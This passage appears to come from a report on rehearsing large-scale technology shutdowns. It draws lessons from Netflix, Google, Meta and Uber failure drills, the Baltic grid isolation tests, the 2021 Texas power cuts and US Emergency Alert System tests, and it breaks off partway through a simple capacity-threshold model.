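Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey, which terminates virtual machines (rented slices of a physical server) at random. It runs only in office hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Its main effect was to get Netflix's engineers into the habit of designing every service to survive the loss of a machine, since any machine might be terminated on any weekday.

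A bigger exercise, Chaos Kong, rehearses the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud, where Netflix rents its computers. Netflix ran it every month in 2017. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirect customers' requests from one region to the others. The computers in that region keep running, so the exercise would probably miss a service elsewhere that still fetches data from them.

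Netflix judges the result by counting how many customers start a video each second, a number that follows a predictable daily curve. In a smaller experiment, engineers might cause a failure, for a small percentage of users, in the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching, and then compare those users with a control group. They can end the experiment early if internal measurements look bad, even when viewers have noticed nothing.

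Evacuating a region once took Netflix about 45 minutes, according to *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat*. For about 35 of those minutes, engineers were waiting for the other regions to start enough machines. They began keeping a pool of machines ready, which cut the total to seven minutes. Blohowiak (2018), in *Availability, Latency, and Cost*, wrote that evacuations used to involve vice-presidents but by then usually ended with a short "all is well" email.

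### What Google's tests found

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) exercise runs for several days each year. Krishnan (2012) explains in *Weathering the Unexpected* that Google breaks live systems and forbids key experts and managers to help, to test the remaining staff as well as the machines.

Google's first tests were safe, and some were not very useful, but they got teams to take part. Google then took down the main servers that stored its source code, and found several critical functions that depended on them and had no copy elsewhere. After fixing those, it simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by taking down a data centre and disconnecting its headquarters in Mountain View.

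Some teams had planned to move their services from the data centre to their own workstations, which were in Mountain View and so were cut off too. The loss of the data centre also broke the log-in systems in ways few had expected, and most teams could not use their workstations. With no work to do, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafés.

Offices in other parts of the world were supposed to take over emergency duty, but the setting that would have sent them the alerts depended on a system that was down. A system for tracking approvals moved to another site successfully, but it was useless there because everyone who could give the critical approvals or change the list of approvers was in Mountain View.

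Google also had a written plan for an emergency conference call. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. Because Google had fixed that problem by the next exercise, more than 100 people dialed in, which revealed that the line held only 40. Somebody then put the call on hold, and the hold music played to everyone on the line.

Another test simulated a long power cut. A data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel for its generators while the usual approvers at headquarters were unavailable. Google had a documented process for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. An employee offered to put the six-digit bill on a personal credit card.

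A document review would probably have missed the problems with the conference call and the spending process, since Google had written procedures for both. A tabletop exercise might have revealed them, along with the concentration of approvers in one place, if the facilitator had made people find the plan and dial the number. Discussion probably would not have revealed the log-in failure, because few people expected it.

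Krishnan gives no total for the faults found, and the ones described may well be the more memorable. Hundreds of staff worked on DiRT over several days, and it caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Google's *Emergency Response*, part of its handbook for engineers, covers such accidents under the heading "Test-Induced Emergency".

Google limits the damage with a few rules:

- Technical staff from several departments review each test, which must come with a plan for reversing it.
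- Engineers may first try a new kind of test in an isolated copy of the system, although the copy's settings can differ from the real ones.
- A team that knows its service would fail can declare this and be left out, since an outage would teach nobody anything. No team can be excused by predicting that its service would pass.
- A command centre follows all the tests at once, and its experts step in to reverse a test or repair the fault.
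- The programme starts with small tests and a few willing teams, and grows as it proves useful.

The rule on known failures would also suit hospitals. If staff already know that their ward has no paper drug charts, they don't need a shutdown to confirm it.

### A Facebook drill, step by step

Facebook's team, Project Storm, also began with small shutdowns, according to AIwire (2016). Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014) reported that the company shut down a whole data centre for a day in 2014. @Scale, however, states that the company had never shut down a fully functioning production region before 2022. The most likely explanation is that the 2014 test disconnected the data centre without cutting power to its servers, as the company's later drills did.

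*Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes the software that runs these drills and distinguishes two kinds. In a drain test, which Facebook ran several times a week, the software moves users' requests and much of the internal work out of a data centre as fast as it can without users noticing. In a storm test, held quarterly, engineers also stop data copying and all communication between services in the data centre, then isolate it from the network. Both are partial-live exercises, but a storm test is much closer to the real loss of a data centre.

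A drain test goes roughly like this:

1. The team chooses the data centre that has gone longest without a test. It varies the hour, so some tests fall at peak times.
2. Maelstrom opens that site's "runbook", a list of tasks with the order in which they must happen. The runbook for moving users' traffic out of one data centre had 79 tasks and 109 dependencies between them.
3. Before starting a task, the software checks that the service is healthy and that every task it depends on has finished.
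4. It moves web requests first and the services behind them afterwards, so that no web page asks for data from a service that has already gone. It might move web traffic in five steps of 20 percent, with a wait after each. For a messaging service, it sends new conversations elsewhere and cuts the remaining connections once few are left.
5. Throughout, it watches the health of the other data centres and slows down if they show signs of overload.
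6. If a check fails, the drain stops there. The software also alerts an operator when a task takes suspiciously long compared with earlier runs, and holds back the tasks that follow until the operator intervenes.
7. After a period that varies from test to test, it brings the traffic back, again in order. Engineers investigate anything users noticed and schedule another test to check the repair.

Stalls were rare, about one in several dozen tests. In a real disaster, operators can override the checks, and the team reviews each override afterwards.

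Facebook's early drain tests covered only web servers, took more than 10 hours and were interrupted many times as engineers discovered unknown dependencies. By 2018 Facebook could move all its users' traffic out of any data centre in under 40 minutes. It had run hundreds of drain tests in four years and used the same software in more than 100 real failures.

Veeraraghavan and colleagues describe some of the problems the tests found but do not count them. In one test, the operators brought web traffic back at minute 55 while a service it relied on was still off. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until somebody restored the missing service at minute 375. The engineers then added the dependency to the runbook. They found drain tests a more reliable check for such dependencies than analysing the system's logs.

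Bringing a site back takes longer than emptying it. In one real disaster, the software removed the web traffic in 10 minutes but took 50 to return it, because the site's caches, which hold ready copies of popular data, were empty. After another incident, a storage system copied the data it had missed at more than ten times its normal rate, which filled the network and delayed other services. Facebook then limited how much of the network each service could use.

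### The outage of 4 October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that someone had issued a command during routine maintenance to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the company's private network linking its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone instead. A checking tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

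A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. If one of these sites cannot reach the data centres, the rule treats the site's own connection as faulty, and the site stops announcing itself to the rest of the internet. This works well when one site has a problem, because users go to another. On 4 October every site lost contact at once, so they all stopped announcing themselves, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though they were still running.

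Engineers could not log in remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency one were down. Losing the address servers also broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reported that employees were locked out of their offices. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, get through physical security and work on equipment designed to be hard to tamper with.

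Facebook admitted that it had never run a storm simulating the loss of the global backbone. Three years earlier, Veeraraghavan and colleagues had written that they assumed a disaster would affect only a fraction of the infrastructure. Every drill needed healthy data centres to receive the traffic, a network to carry it, and working tools for the people in charge. All the data centres and the drill itself depended on the backbone, so disconnecting it for a test would have taken the whole company offline.

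A tabletop exercise, however, could have revealed the log-in problem without anyone unplugging the backbone. It could have started from the assumption that the backbone was gone and asked each engineer how they would reach a router. As with the Vermont hospital whose offline copies ran out after a few days, the cheapest format could have exposed a fault that the more realistic drills could not.

The drills did help with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts during the outage, and restoring all the traffic suddenly could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed the caches. Engineers had practised bringing back one data centre or region at a time and raising the load gradually. They did the same on a larger scale, and the services returned without another general failure.

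This is the company's own judgement, written a day after an embarrassing failure, and nobody can test it by repeating the restart with untrained staff. But it is plausible, because the cold caches and surges of traffic were problems Facebook had already met when restoring single sites. The practice helped with the part of the emergency that resembled the drills, but was little use in the hours before that, when engineers were trying to get in.

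### Cutting the power, 2022 to 2026

Facebook renamed itself Meta later that month, and its tests have since become harsher. In the winter of 2022, a European electricity provider seemed likely to ask one of its sites to cut demand by 50 to 100 percent. Meta's drills had disconnected regions but left the servers on, so it did not know whether it could turn a working region off and on again. (A full-size region has five or six buildings and uses up to 150 megawatts.)

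It therefore created the Power Storm, in which staff move the traffic away, shut down every server in the region, and then restart everything. In the first version, the program that manages all the others also responded to the shutdown signal and switched itself off before it had finished stopping the rest. An organisation could make the same mistake by sending home the people who are supposed to supervise a shutdown.

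Meta has also disconnected two regions at once. It judged that buying enough spare machines for such a loss would be impractical, so its services turn off minor features, delay less urgent work and, as a last resort, reject some requests. @Scale reports that these tests can affect users, so the company runs fewer of them and extrapolates from smaller ones.

Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (June 2026) describes a test without the few hours' notice that a Power Storm gives. Engineers cut the electricity to an entire region at once. They began with new regions not yet in service and worked up to large production regions that store data and run AI workloads. The company accepts brief errors and some broken equipment, but not lost data, permanent damage to the building or lasting effects in other regions. The tests exposed circular dependencies, in which each program needed another to be running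 before it could start. Meta has not yet tried this on a region that serves users directly.

Years of drills had not removed every circular dependency at Meta. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a near miss there in which a faulty update made a scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs, shut down jobs it should have left running, including a database that the scheduler needed. The scheduler then failed too, and engineers could not undo the update in the usual way. They recovered with a tool for starting programs without a scheduler, which Meta had tested in advance. Meta introduces updates in stages, so only one data centre was affected, and engineers moved its traffic elsewhere. Engineers rarely need the recovery tool, so Meta now makes the team practise with it regularly.

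The ride-hailing company Uber goes further by stopping its less important services when one of its two regions fails at a busy time, so that the essential ones can use their computers. Many of the stopped services may stay off for up to an hour, and those used only for testing stay off until the failure is over. Uber used to pay for enough computers in each region to carry all its traffic worldwide, although it needed all of them for less than 20 hours a year on average. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company is reducing this from twice the necessary capacity to 1.3 times.

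This is safe only if essential services can work without the others, and at first many could not. Software that examined live traffic and source code found 4,155 unsafe dependencies. Engineers then blocked traffic to the less important services in steps, from 0 to 100 percent, and held about 43 drills on the live system. In a real failure on 26 January 2026, Uber ran from one region for about 17 hours, and its core trip service stayed 99.97 percent available in its 100 largest cities.

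Facebook found that live tests reveal dependencies better than analysis does. Uber's experience seems to contradict this, but its engineers already knew what kind of fault they were looking for, and a program can search for a known pattern in thousands of places. The drills turned up things nobody had thought to search for, such as drivers taking longer to respond at certain airports. Live drills are therefore better at revealing unfamiliar faults, though it probably takes less work to find more examples of a familiar one through analysis.

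### Why these tests are cheap, and for whom

Companies can disconnect a data centre during normal operations mainly because they have spare capacity. Meta keeps enough extra computers to absorb the loss of one region. The drill itself costs little because Meta has already paid for those computers, but Uber's old arrangement shows how expensive spare capacity can be. Few societies keep a second set of hospitals or banks idle, and the more of a system they switch off, the more spare capacity they would need.

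These tests are also quick to reverse. Facebook could redirect web requests in less than a minute, and when a test went wrong, affected users usually got a slow page or a dropped connection. A government might be able to turn a technology back on almost as quickly, but that would not make up for treatment a patient missed while it was off.

A single owner can also order the test, see all the measurements and make each team repair its own faults. This is hard even inside one company. Uber needed about 50 engineers at the centre, the cooperation of hundreds of teams and a two-year rollout. An owner has no such authority over other companies, which is why Netflix can only simulate losing an Amazon region. No government owns all the hospitals, banks and software companies that a national shutdown would affect. Legislation can give a government some of this authority, as Taiwan showed when it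 had telecoms operators slow mobile data for half an hour, but a government would still have to persuade thousands of separate organisations to report and fix what went wrong.

A society rehearsing a shutdown would also have a different aim, which is to learn how to work without the technology. When Facebook drains a data centre, its users carry on using Facebook, because the fallback is another copy of the same technology. A company that runs AI models could learn a good deal about stopping and restarting its data centres by draining them in the same way, but its customers would not learn how to work without AI, because another data centre would still handle their requests.

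## Power grids: the Baltic isolation tests and the Texas outages of 2021

Meta can switch off a whole region because spare computers elsewhere take over the work. Electricity grids have much less slack because they store little power, so power stations have to generate almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. Operators can see whether supply matches demand from the grid's frequency, which is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. It depends on how fast the big generators spin. When customers take more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the entire grid. Operators therefore cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, and try to rotate the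 cut among areas in a rolling outage.

The Baltic states spent years preparing to switch power grids in February 2025, and the switch did not affect their customers. During the Texas outages of February 2021, grid operators had minutes to start cutting off power to millions of people.

### Lithuania alone, April 2023

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used to share a grid with Russia and Belarus, and operators in Russia regulated its frequency. The three countries wanted to join the continental European grid through Poland instead, but first had to find out whether they could hold a steady frequency by themselves.

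The Baltic isolation tests went in steps. On 4 December 2021, Lithuania and Poland ran their systems together for about 10 hours without disturbing customers, according to Argus Media's *Litgrid, PSE conduct first synchronous connection test* (2021). The next steps, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Lithuanians and Poles carried out an emergency support test*, were a test of Lithuania on its own in 2022 and then a joint test of all three Baltic countries.

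The Lithuanian test was postponed to Saturday, 22 April 2023. The national operator, Litgrid, kept the lines to Latvia, Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad disconnected from 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. BalticWind.EU's *Litgrid completed the isolated operation test of the Lithuanian electricity system* reports that customers got electricity from Lithuanian power stations and over links to Poland and Sweden. Those links carry direct current, so Lithuania could import power over them without sharing its neighbours' frequency. Litgrid's dispatchers controlled the frequency alone for the first time since the country regained independence.

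The Lithuanian test was a partial-live exercise that was easy to reverse, because Litgrid could reconnect the lines that evening. Latvia and Estonia stayed on the Russian-run system. Elering, the Estonian operator, took precautions anyway and had no malfunctions, according to its announcement *The Lithuanian isolated operation test did not cause any malfunctions* (2023). The test could not show whether dispatchers in all three countries could balance one isolated grid together.

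Lithuania's test was also meant to persuade Latvia and Estonia to move faster. Lithuania wanted to switch grids in 2024, a year ahead of the common plan, according to LRT's *Lithuania completes electricity grid test*. Its energy minister said that the other two countries needed more technical arguments for an earlier switch and that the test was a major one (The Baltic Times' *Energy minister hails Lithuania's test as argument for Baltic states*). The three countries still waited until 2025. According to Elering's *Lithuania is planning an isolated operation test of its electricity system* (2023), the joint test had to wait until all the new lines and control equipment were in place. A good result in Lithuania could not change that, so Estonia's reason for delay was sensible.

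### Twenty-nine hours alone, February 2025

In July 2024 the Baltic operators told their Russian counterpart that they would not extend their agreement beyond 7 February 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2025). Much of the preparation was already several years old. Latvia, for example, worked with its neighbours to upgrade or rebuild more than 500 kilometres of high-voltage line on its territory. It also installed large batteries and synchronous compensators, which are heavy spinning machines that steady a grid without generating power. Litgrid, the Lithuanian operator, completed 12 projects, including new lines and a system for assessing frequency stability. The Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Energy independence secured* lists the 2023 test alongside the construction work.

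The three Baltic countries disconnected from the Russian-run system at 9:09 a.m. on Saturday, 8 February, and joined the continental grid at 2:05 p.m. the next day, according to *In one heartbeat with Europe* (2025), an announcement by the Latvian operator AST. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, gives the same time for the connection. The countries' grids ran on their own for almost 29 hours in between.

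On Saturday the operators switched generators on and off and watched how the frequency changed. During these tests a unit at the Elektrėnai power station in Lithuania disconnected unexpectedly. The grid coped as well as it had with the planned disconnections, and AST's *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful* describes the accident as an extra test. It may have been the most informative one, although the dispatchers were already on alert. On Sunday morning the operators varied the voltage on the main 330-kilovolt network, and it stayed within the planned range.

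Earlier plans had treated the joint test and the change of grid as separate events, but the operators combined them. The Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid* described the Saturday as an "isolated operation test", but the agreement with Russia had expired the night before, and this full-live exercise had no planned return to the old system. That was a reasonable risk because Lithuania had already held its own frequency for 10 hours and engineers had tested an emergency connection to the European grid through Poland. After the switch, European operators monitored the connection as a trial until November 2025, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project* (2025).

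The test was probably cheap compared with the lines, batteries and compensators, which the countries needed anyway to change grids. AST credits the EU with significant funding but gives no total for the project or the test. The test caused almost no disruption, which also limits what it could show. The Baltic states gave up Russian frequency control, but nobody had to do without electricity, and a weekend could not show how the grid would cope over several weeks. Ukraine learned this when it disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian system on 24 February 2022, hours before the full-scale invasion, and ran alone for 21 days while under attack, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *Ukraine welcomes successful synchronization*.

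### Forty minutes in Texas

ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of Texas's electricity demand, runs a separate grid too. It could import no more than 1,220 megawatts (MW) from neighbouring grids, less than 2 percent of its record winter demand. In mid-February 2021 an arctic front froze power stations and gas wells just as Texans turned up their heating. The fullest account of what followed is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids.

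Power stations began to fail faster than ERCOT could replace them shortly after midnight on 15 February. It ordered utilities to cut off customers in steps:

| Time | Total cut ordered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 59.94 Hz |
| 1:45 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 59.82 Hz |
| 1:50 a.m. | 5,000 MW | 59.50 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 8,500 MW | 59.31 Hz |
| 2:00 a.m. | 10,500 MW | Above 60 Hz two minutes later |

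At 59.4 hertz a nine-minute clock started. If the frequency had stayed below that level for nine minutes, protective switches would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation and might have blacked out the whole grid. It stayed below for four minutes and 23 seconds. (A member of Congress later put the figure to ERCOT as four minutes and 37 seconds. In its reply, ERCOT (2021) agreed that there could have been a blackout if it had not cut demand.)

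ERCOT ordered the cuts quickly, without debate, because its procedures specified the reserve levels at which it had to declare each stage of emergency, and each utility's share of a cut was fixed in advance. Oncor had the largest share, 36 percent. The hospital leaders in Vermont had no such policy to follow when they disconnected their network. Anyone planning a shutdown could do as ERCOT did and agree on the trigger beforehand.

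About 4,000 MW of coal and gas generation shut down because the frequency was too low or changing too fast, even though the nine-minute limit was never reached. At one large coal unit, the changing frequency disrupted the boiler controls and the pressure rose too high. A simulation that assumed every station would stay connected for the full nine minutes would have missed these shutdowns.

The cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening and continued for more than 70 hours. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages.

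### Why the cuts did not rotate

Oncor aimed to rotate outages among customers every 15 to 30 minutes, according to the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*. Instead, many customers went without power for days while others never lost it.

The reason was a shortage of circuits available for rotation. Utilities mostly switch whole circuits on and off, not individual buildings. A circuit that serves a hospital, a police station or a water plant is exempt from cuts, and so is every house on it. Utilities also had to reserve circuits carrying at least a quarter of demand for automatic cuts, which happen within half a second if the grid's frequency collapses. They could rotate outages only among the remaining circuits. Switching by circuit would also matter to anyone hoping to stop an AI system by cutting its power.

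Suppose a utility has 100 equal circuits, of which 40 are critical and 25 are in reserve, leaving 35 for rotating outages. If ERCOT orders it to cut 10 circuits, each of the 35 is off for about 17 minutes an hour, rising to about 51 minutes if the order is for 30. At 35, all of them stay off, and any further cuts have to come from the reserve. Texan utilities did use their reserve circuits, which left the grid with less protection against another sudden collapse.

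Oncor's real position was similar. Its chief executive, Allen Nye, told state senators that about 40 percent of customers kept their power because they shared a circuit with a critical site. Nye woke up to find the lights on at home, which was far from any critical site, and asked the company to cut the power, which also cut off the neighbours (CBS News' *At Texas Capitol Hearing, Oncor CEO Explains Whose Lights Stayed On*). In Austin, the manager of the city's utility said that all the circuits still on served places such as hospitals and water treatment centres, so it had no more circuits to switch off in order to restore others.

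Rotating outages had worked in Texas ten years earlier. ERCOT's chief executive told S&P Global (2021) that the February 2011 cuts lasted 7.5 hours and were small enough for utilities to rotate. That success was poor evidence that rotation would work in a much larger cut, because rotation fails only when a cut requires switching off nearly all the available circuits.

ERCOT skipped its winter 2020 drills for cutting demand because of the pandemic, but the drills probably would not have exposed the problem. The utilities had planned for much smaller cuts than the 2021 emergency required, and staff usually practise a plan at the size it was written for. A planner could have calculated the limit from a list of circuits in an afternoon.

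### Cutting off the gas that fuels the power stations

Just over half of ERCOT's generating capacity burned gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply the gas need electricity. Most of the gas producers and processors that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical sites. When utilities cut power to the circuits serving these sites, some stopped working, less gas reached the power stations, and the electricity shortage grew.

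Oncor had 35 gas sites on its critical list before the storm. It added another 168 during the emergency, as gas companies telephoned to ask for power. One reason so many were missing was that the form for claiming critical status excluded "field services", a term the industry normally takes to include gas producers. At least one producer had also enrolled some of its sites in a scheme that let ERCOT disconnect them whenever power ran short.

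The power cuts ordered by ERCOT made the fuel shortage worse, but they did not start it. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 percent already had trouble before ERCOT ordered any cuts. Over the whole cold spell, loss of power accounted for 23.5 percent of the fall in gas production, while freezing and other effects of the weather accounted for 58 percent. The 23.5 percent includes sites that lost power because ice brought down the lines, rather than because of the cuts.

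This was a circular dependency like the ones Meta found, but it was harder for any one organisation to see because ERCOT ordered the cuts, the utilities chose the circuits, and the gas companies answered to a different state regulator. A tabletop exercise might have revealed the problem if the organisers had invited the gas companies and asked each what would happen when its circuit lost power.

### Rolling outages as tests

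A rolling outage, like a partial-live exercise, can produce information that a discussion would not. In Texas, about 41 of the generating units that had trouble could burn a second fuel, usually oil. Operators tried to switch 14 of them. Three failed to switch, nine switched but then broke down or lost output, and two worked properly. Operators reported that one unit had never run on its second fuel before. On the neighbouring grid to the north, 37 of 38 units switched successfully. Planners can use these figures to judge how reliable a fallback is, but running each unit on its second fuel for a few hours in mild weather would have exposed the worst faults more cheaply.

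The outages also left households without a safe way to keep warm. People used running cars and open fires, and some died of carbon monoxide poisoning or in house fires. Broken pipes and power cuts lowered the water pressure, and more than 14 million people in Texan cities had to boil their water. The economic losses were between $80 billion and $130 billion by one Federal Reserve estimate. No organiser could justify an exercise that caused losses on that scale, so planners have to learn as much as possible from outages that happen anyway.

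Unplanned outages are hard to learn from because nobody has measured how things worked just beforehand or posted observers. In Texas, the cold was also causing damage, and it is often impossible to say whether the weather or the power cut caused a particular failure. The cuts were also uneven. Hospitals and emergency call centres kept their power, so the outage provided the least evidence about the places where backup generators matter most.

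The records also varied in detail. ERCOT could reconstruct the frequency second by second, but gas companies reported their production by the day, from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., so FERC and NERC could not separate the hours before the first cut from the hours after it. NERC's database of generator failures had no code for shutdowns caused by unstable frequency, so the investigators had to ask the owners what had happened. The Baltic operators learned more from each disconnection because they had decided beforehand what to switch off and what to measure.

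Long outages can also make the restart harder. When a circuit comes back after many hours, motors start together and heaters that normally run at different times all run at once, so the circuit can draw far more power than its usual peak. FERC and NERC advised utilities to simulate this before the next emergency, which they can do without disconnecting any customers.

### Learning from repetition

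In February 2021, cold weather put the reliability of the American grid at risk for the fourth time in ten years. Texas had learned something from the 2011 outages. Afterwards, ERCOT and the regional reliability body began visiting 75 to 80 generating units a year to check their preparations for winter, and ERCOT lost less power to frozen instruments in later cold spells.

The larger repairs mostly didn't happen. After the 2011 outages, FERC and NERC had advised utilities to review which gas sites were critical, and power companies to insulate and shelter vulnerable equipment. When investigators asked after the 2021 outages, more than 40 percent of the generating companies in Texas and the neighbouring southern region said they had not adopted specific recommendations. Generating companies in Texas also had to declare each year that they had prepared for winter. About 82 percent of those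 that made the declaration had at least one unit that shut down or lost output because of freezing in 2021. Four out of five generating units that failed because of freezing did so at temperatures they were supposedly designed to withstand.

Cost was one reason. The companies asked how they would recover the money spent protecting equipment against rare storms, and one response to a proposed standard suggested that it might be "another 30 years" before the next bad one. The second storm came ten years after the first. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas later calculated that, with one such freeze a decade, spending up to $430 million a year on prevention would be worthwhile.

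Facebook's engineers got much faster at emptying data centres of traffic through frequent drills, and the company had to repair the faults it found. In Texas, emergencies were years apart, which gave people time to forget them, and others suffered more from the outages than the companies that would have paid for repairs. Repetition seems to help only when it is frequent and somebody has to act on the results.

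In August 2021 FERC approved the first mandatory standard requiring generating companies to keep a cold-weather plan. It took effect in April 2023. The plan had to list measures against freezing, but the standard did not require companies to install any particular one.

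## Whether a partial or regional shutdown reveals failures that appear only at full scale

A shutdown rehearsal in one region may go well and still miss failures that would occur in a nationwide shutdown. Similarly, Texas utilities managed to rotate power cuts in 2011 but not in the much larger emergency of 2021. There is little direct evidence on how often regional rehearsals miss such failures, because few organisations test a system in parts for years and then test all of it at once.

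The American Emergency Alert System (EAS) is a useful exception. Its tests send a message rather than shut anything down, but the results give some idea of how much decades of local tests can miss.

### Local and national tests of the Emergency Alert System

The EAS exists so that the president can speak live to the whole country in an emergency. FEMA sends the alert by telephone to a small group of radio stations, called Primary Entry Point stations. Selected local stations listen to these entry stations and rebroadcast the alert, and the remaining radio, television and cable companies pick it up from the local stations. The alert should reach all of them in about 40 seconds.

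Until 2011, people tested this chain only in pieces. Stations took part in weekly and monthly tests within their own area or state, and FEMA regularly checked its connection to the entry stations. The system's direct predecessor dated from 1963, but nobody had sent an alert through the whole chain nationwide. FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, first did so at 2 p.m. on 9 November 2011, after about two years of planning and two live trials in Alaska.

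The FCC's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013) reports that 82 percent of the 16,731 stations and cable systems it counted received the alert, including 83 percent of broadcasters and 73 percent of cable systems. The FCC gave no overall figure for how many passed the alert on, and many stations never filed the required report. Results varied so much by state that a regional test in Texas would have made the system look almost perfect. Texan broadcasters said that only 22 of their 1,252 stations had missed the alert, while most stations in Oregon could not broadcast all of it.

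Local tests could hardly have found some of the faults:

- A malfunction at FEMA's end of the chain added a second set of opening codes to the alert. This garbled the sound at many stations, and some repeated the message or broadcast silence. Local tests started further down the chain.
- No location code existed for the whole country, so the organisers used the code for Washington, D.C. Some equipment elsewhere rejected the alert as meant for another area.
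- The alert carried a start time of 2:03 p.m. One manufacturer's equipment waited three minutes for it, while other equipment broadcast the alert at once.

Several problems combined in Oregon. Portland had no entry station, so a public radio station there received the alert from a satellite channel run by National Public Radio. The sound was poor, a second set of tones arrived within seconds, and the station's equipment then rejected the Washington code and cut the alert off. Listeners across much of the state heard only the first few seconds.

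FEMA could probably have found the problems with the location and time codes without a national test, by sending the national alert to one device from each manufacturer. The codes caused trouble because the alert differed from the ones stations were used to, not because it went to more stations. Ordinary local alerts also use recorded messages instead of a live broadcast from Washington. Local tests had therefore missed some faults because they tested something slightly different, and correcting that is much cheaper than testing at full scale.

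FEMA later added a second route, an internet feed that stations check for new alerts. In the table below, the 2016 and 2017 results come from the FCC's *September 27, 2017 Nationwide EAS Test* (2018), the 2018 results from TV Technology's *Nationwide EAS Test Results Reveal Strong TV/Cable Participation*, and the 2019 and 2021 results from *FCC: 2021 National EAS Test Showed Improvement* (2022).

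| National test | Route | Received the alert | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Broadcast chain only | 82% | No overall figure |
| 2016 | Internet and broadcast | 95.4% | 85.8% |
| 2017 | Internet and broadcast | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| 2018 | Internet and broadcast | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| 2019 | Broadcast chain only | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| 2021 | Broadcast chain only | 89.3% | 87.1% |
| 2023 | Internet and broadcast | 96.6% | 93.6% |

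After three good results in a row, FEMA left the internet feed out of its 2019 test to find out what would happen in an emergency without it. The share of stations reached fell almost exactly to its 2011 level. That match is partly luck, because the set of reporting stations differed between the two years. But most of the earlier improvement probably came from the internet feed rather than from repairs to the broadcast chain.

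The 2019 test also showed FEMA where the chain was weak. Success depended on the entry stations, the first in the chain, according to NAB Pilot, the technology arm of the broadcasters' trade association. FEMA began testing these stations weekly and running monthly tests in several states (*FCC Report on 2019 Nationwide Emergency Alert Test*). By 2021 the number of entry stations with technical problems had fallen from 12 to seven out of 76. The FCC thought it reasonable to infer that this contributed significantly to the better results (*National EAS Test Showed Improvement, FCC Says*). Small, frequent tests seem to have worked well once the national test had shown which problems they should target.

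The most recent national test, on 17 November 2026, had no major technical issues, according to initial reports in Langan (2026), *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*. Stations have until 4 January 2027 to file detailed results (EconoTimes, *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted*, 2026).

### Why a part can pass when the whole would fail

A partial shutdown can hide failures that would appear at full scale, most obviously because unaffected areas can help. A hospital that loses its records can divert patients only while its neighbours still have theirs. The internet feed similarly helped the Emergency Alert System from 2016 to 2018 by delivering the alert to stations that would otherwise have missed it.

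A shared dependency may also stay on throughout a partial test. For years Facebook ran drills that disconnected data centres, but none simulated the loss of the backbone they all relied on. The local EAS tests likewise never used FEMA's link to the entry stations as part of a complete alert.

Some failures appear only when the share switched off, or the load on the fallback, passes a certain level. One such failure occurred in Germany on 10 September 2020, the country's first national warning day. The federal warning centre was supposed to send a single test alert at 11:00 through MoWaS, a warning system that local control centres also use. According to a document from the North Rhine-Westphalia state parliament, some control centres in other states ignored the plan and sent their own alerts at the same moment. Users waiting for the national alert also kept refreshing their inboxes. The system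 overloaded, and the alert arrived at 11:31.

The head of the federal civil protection office told the news agency dpa that about 30 other alerts went out almost simultaneously, and blamed the control centres for breaking the agreement (quoted in a freedom-of-information reply from the office, BBK 2020). But local officials might well send their own alerts in a real national emergency, so the breach made the test more realistic. The next day, Fraunhofer FOKUS, the research institute that develops the competing warning app KATWARN, announced that the app had proved reliable in regional use (*Warn-Apps funktionieren!*, 2020). That may be true, but MoWaS users could also have reported good regional performance before the warning day.

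Finally, after a full-scale shutdown, everything may have to restart at once. A region that restarts alone can draw electricity, data and experienced staff from regions that never stopped. After a national shutdown, every region needs these resources at the same time, and some suppliers are trying to restart too.

### A worked threshold

A simple model shows how a threshold can hide from a partial test. Suppose a service runs in N equal regions. Each carries a load L and has spare capacity s, so it can carry at most L + s. If k regions shut down and their users move elsewhere, the remaining N − k regions have to carry the whole load, NL. They overload when

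NL > (N − k)(L + s),

which rearranges to

k/N > s/(L + s).

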